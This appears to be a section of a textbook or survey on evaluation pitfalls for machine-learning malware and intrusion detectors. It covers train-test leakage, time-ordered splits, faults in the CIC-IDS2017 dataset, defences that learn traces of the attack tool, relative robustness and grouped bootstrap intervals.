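*Leakage* occurs when information that would be unavailable in practice influences the detector, its settings or the defence before the test. Arp and colleagues call it data snooping. They examined 30 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences, with two reviewers for each paper, and found leakage at least partly present in 73% of them. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem, affected 90%. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls they looked for, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances.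 The papers are not a random sample, but all had passed review at selective conferences.

| Form of leakage | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of one parent in both training and test data | List the parent of every sample and look for parents on both sides | Split the parents first, then make the variants |
| Near-duplicates | Measure the distance from each test sample to the nearest training sample | Put similar objects in groups and keep each group on one side |
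| Training on later data than the test | Compare the newest training sample and label with the oldest test sample | Split by date, and use only labels known at that date |
| Scaling or feature selection fitted on all data | Alter the test data and see whether the training vectors or selected features change | Fit every preparation step on training data alone |
| Traces of the attack tool | Pass benign objects through the same tool and count the false alarms | Train and test with such benign objects, and add a second tool |
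| A defence tuned on the attack that judges it | Run an attack that nobody used during development | Reserve some transformations and search methods for the final test |

Leakage usually makes a defence look better than it is, but it can do the same for an attack. For example, a tester might try 20 settings of an attack on the test malware and report only the best one. Choosing the setting on separate parent samples avoids this.

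### Copies on both sides of the split

Suppose a developer makes 50 variants of each of 20 parent programs, mixes them and puts a random 80% into the training data. The chance that a given parent has no variant in the training data is $0.2^{50}$, which is practically zero. The detector can then pass the test by recognising the 20 programs it has already seen, so the test cannot show whether it would recognise a modified version of a new one. A poisoning experiment can have the same problem. Košťál and Jureček added mislabelled adversarial samples that made up 0.5% of the training data, and evasion of the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. If the poisoned and test files share parents, this increase may not carry over to new malware.

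Objects with different parents can still share a lot of content. Arp and colleagues studied programs that identify the author of source code, using 1,632 files from a programming contest. Many contestants had pasted the same personal template into all their solutions, including parts they did not need. Removing unused code from the test files reduced the accuracy of two published methods by 48%. After the methods were retrained on cleaned files, their accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. They could therefore learn real differences in style, but had relied on the templates when those were available. Malware families also reuse code, so splitting by parent may not be strict enough.

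The near-duplicate check should include benign training data. Chaitou, Robert and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to Adversarial Training for IDSs and Mitigation*, point out that changing an attack record can produce a vector identical to a benign record. A classifier gives identical vectors the same output, so it cannot flag this variant without also flagging the benign record. If the variant is a working attack, the feature mapping has discarded the information that distinguishes it from the benign record. A variant that nobody has tested may be harmless traffic that kept the "attack" label of the record it was made from.

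They propose removing such benign records from the training data or relabelling them as attacks. Both could help the detector catch the variants, but they could also increase false alarms on legitimate traffic. The tester must therefore leave the benign test records as they are, because removing them from the test data as well would hide any increase in false alarms.

### Training on the future

In use, a malware detector has to classify files created after it was trained. A random split can put newer files in the training set than in the test set, so a file from 2016 can help the model recognise a related file from 2014. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on DREBIN and MaMaDroid, a classifier based on the order in which an app calls functions. The dataset contained 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. The table shows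 the F1 scores.

| How the apps were split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random parts, each used once for testing | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Later apps for training, earlier apps for testing | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign apps and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Earlier apps for training, later apps for testing | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In the third row, the test malware is newer than the training malware, but the result is still inflated. If the benign apps come from different years than the malware, a classifier can learn to recognise the year, for instance from functions introduced in a new version of Android. Checking only the malware's dates would not reveal this problem.

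The drop from the first row to the last reflects more than leakage. The detector trained on 90% of the collection in the random split but only on 2014 data in the time-ordered split, so less training data may explain some of the drop. The detector in the last row also went up to two years without an update. A company that retrains every month should do better, although the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

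Even with a correct time split, an unrealistic proportion of malware can inflate the F1 score. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, F1 in the time-ordered test was 0.94 for DREBIN and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. A classifier that labelled every app malicious would score 0.95 on such data. They recommend using a realistic proportion of malware in the test set, which they estimate at 10% for Android.

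Labels can also leak future information. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus results for a file take about a year to stabilize. A model trained on files from 2014 with labels from a 2016 scan therefore uses information that no developer had in 2014. Similarly, a test of how a 2024 detector would have performed should not include adversarial training examples made with a technique first published in 2026.

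### Shared preparation steps and faulty datasets

Preparation steps that seem harmless can pass information from the test data to the training data. Suppose the largest training flow has a million bytes and the largest test flow has a billion. If the developer rescales byte counts to between 0 and 1 using all flows, the training flow's count becomes 0.001 instead of 1, so the model trains on numbers that depend on test traffic. In a robustness test, this also shifts any limit on the scaled feature, because the limit depends on the same range. Arp and colleagues found that researchers commonly make this mistake with word weights and embeddings. Feature selection on the full dataset is worse, because it uses the test labels to decide which features the model will use.

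Many network datasets also lack a fixed split. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, surveyed 89 public datasets and found that users often create their own splits, so their results are not comparable. Most public datasets come from laboratory networks. The survey cites earlier work showing that many recorded denial-of-service attacks did not achieve their purpose. A test attack made from one of these recordings has no harmful effect to preserve.

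The network dataset CIC-IDS2017 has several kinds of fault. According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), a timing flaw made the extraction tool CICFlowMeter end connections incorrectly and produce wrong flows. Researchers also found duplicated and miscalculated features, wrong protocols, labelling errors and mistakes in the simulated attacks. If one attack connection becomes several flows, a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A detector may also learn to recognise a fault, such as a feature that is miscalculated mainly in attacks.

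Other researchers have released corrected versions, and Zaro used one of them, then removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This left 171,634 denial-of-service flows but only 6,933 password-guessing flows. Removing exact copies still leaves near-copies, since a program that guesses thousands of passwords produces thousands of similar flows. Corrections also make results harder to compare, because papers can use different data under the same dataset name. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) had already found papers that tested on different interpretations of CIC-IDS2017, some missing whole classes. A report should therefore name the exact release and list every cleaning step, with the number of samples removed from each class.

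Cleaning the data can also cause leakage. If a tester removes files on which antivirus products disagree, the remaining files are probably easier to classify. Dropping every file that the attack tool cannot process similarly limits the result to files that suit the tool. Arp and colleagues call this selective snooping, and they advise against removing samples with uncertain labels from the test data. The tester can report results for these samples separately.

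### Defences that recognise the tool or the attack

A defence trained on the output of an attack tool may learn to recognise the tool. For example, the tool might give every added code section the same name or always insert padding in the same place. This could explain why a random forest retrained on MalGAN's output detected all of it. Accuracy on ordinary benign files does not reveal the problem, because the tool has not modified any of those files.

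Arp and colleagues showed a similar shortcut with Android apps. They combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and DREBIN detected 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it detected 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to tell the markets apart. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a tester who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

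A very simple classifier can expose such shortcuts. Arp and colleagues used a recording of a Mirai botnet infection to compare a complex neural detector with a rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of the attack packets and the neural detector 88.2%. Ordinary traffic seemed to stop when the recorded attack began, which made the attack unusually obvious. If a one-feature rule can separate modified malware from benign files equally well, the tester should identify that feature before crediting the defence.

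A trace is a valid warning sign if real attackers leave it too. But an attacker who learns about it can often remove it, so the tester should report the detection rate with and without the trace.

Even a defence that does not rely on such traces may protect only against the attack used to build it. Bostani and colleagues trained Android malware detectors against several attacks and then tested them with two realistic ones. PK-Greedy, from the Android experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues, uses complete knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid works without that knowledge. JSMA, used only for training, changes feature vectors without checking that an app with those features could exist. The table shows the robustness of a neural network that uses DREBIN's features.

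| Attack used in training | Tested with PK-Greedy | Tested with EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| JSMA | 59.3% | 48.4% |

A developer who trained and tested with PK-Greedy would report 63.6% and prefer that model, although it had almost no resistance to the other attack. PK-Greedy had perfect knowledge of the model but was not the worst case, because the two attacks make different edits. Giving an attacker more knowledge of the model therefore does not replace testing a wider range of transformations. With a more compact set of features, however, training on EvadeDroid protected a neural network and a decision tree well against both attacks. These experiments started from 1,000 malware samples, so a lack of parent samples does not explain the gap.

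Bostani and colleagues also warn against crediting a defence with robustness that the model already had. If $R_v$ is the robust accuracy of the ordinary model in per cent and $R_h$ that of the hardened one, they calculate the *relative robustness*

$$R_{\text{rel}} = 100 \times \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v}$$

A rise from 20% to 30% scores 12.5 because it removes 12.5% of the remaining failures, while a rise from 80% to 90% scores 50 because it removes half of them. The report should still include the original rates, since these scores don't show that the first model still fails 70% of the time.

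They recommend fixed random seeds for large studies, because training each of their more than 1,000 models several times would have taken too much computation. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable but does not show how much it would change with another seed. For one decision tree, robust accuracy was 58.1% when training allowed 50 feature changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. This swing could be due to the limit or to chance in training. Retraining the few most important models with several seeds would help show which.

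### Small test sets and grouped resampling

Strict splitting leaves less data for testing. EMBER2024 has 2,709 files from families absent from the training data, but they come from only 75 families. If these families were of equal size and the within-family correlation were 0.3, the effective sample size would be about 235. A random split gives a larger test set and a narrower interval, which is why some researchers prefer it, but that interval describes performance on relatives of the training samples rather than on new families.

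Rotating the test set recovers some of the lost data. The tester divides the families into, say, five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats this until each group has been the test set. To split by time, the tester trains on everything up to one month, tests on the next, then moves forward a month and repeats. Rotation can be slow with adversarial training. Bostani and colleagues report that training a neural network with PK-Greedy could take around 15 hours per pass over the data.

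*Grouped resampling*, also called the cluster bootstrap, then gives an interval that respects the groups:

1. Draw parents at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the variants of each drawn parent together, and calculate the success rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

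Suppose all 50 variants pass for 18 of 20 parent programs and none pass for the other two. Resampling the 1,000 variants individually gives an interval of 88% to 92% for the pass rate, while resampling the parents gives 75% to 100%. The second interval is wider because it reflects how much the result depends on which 20 programs the tester chose.

What the tester resamples depends on the claim. If the claim is about new samples from five named families, the tester keeps those families fixed and resamples parents within each. If it is about new families, the tester resamples whole families. To compare two defences, the tester should attack the same parents under both and calculate the difference in each resample. This often gives a narrower interval than comparing separate results, because a parent that is easy to disguise affects both defences.

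Resampling adds no information, and it becomes unreliable with few groups. If the attack succeeds for all 20 parents, every resample gives 100% and the interval has no width. A binomial calculation over the parents is better here. It gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 86% on the true success rate. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs unless the tester retrains the model.

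Zaro's test data contain 14,389 attack flows but only four attack types. There are enough flows to estimate how well a classifier detects similar flows from those types, but four types are too few to give a useful interval for the detection rate on a fifth. With so few types, the tester can leave out each one in turn, report the four rates separately and make no claim about an average.
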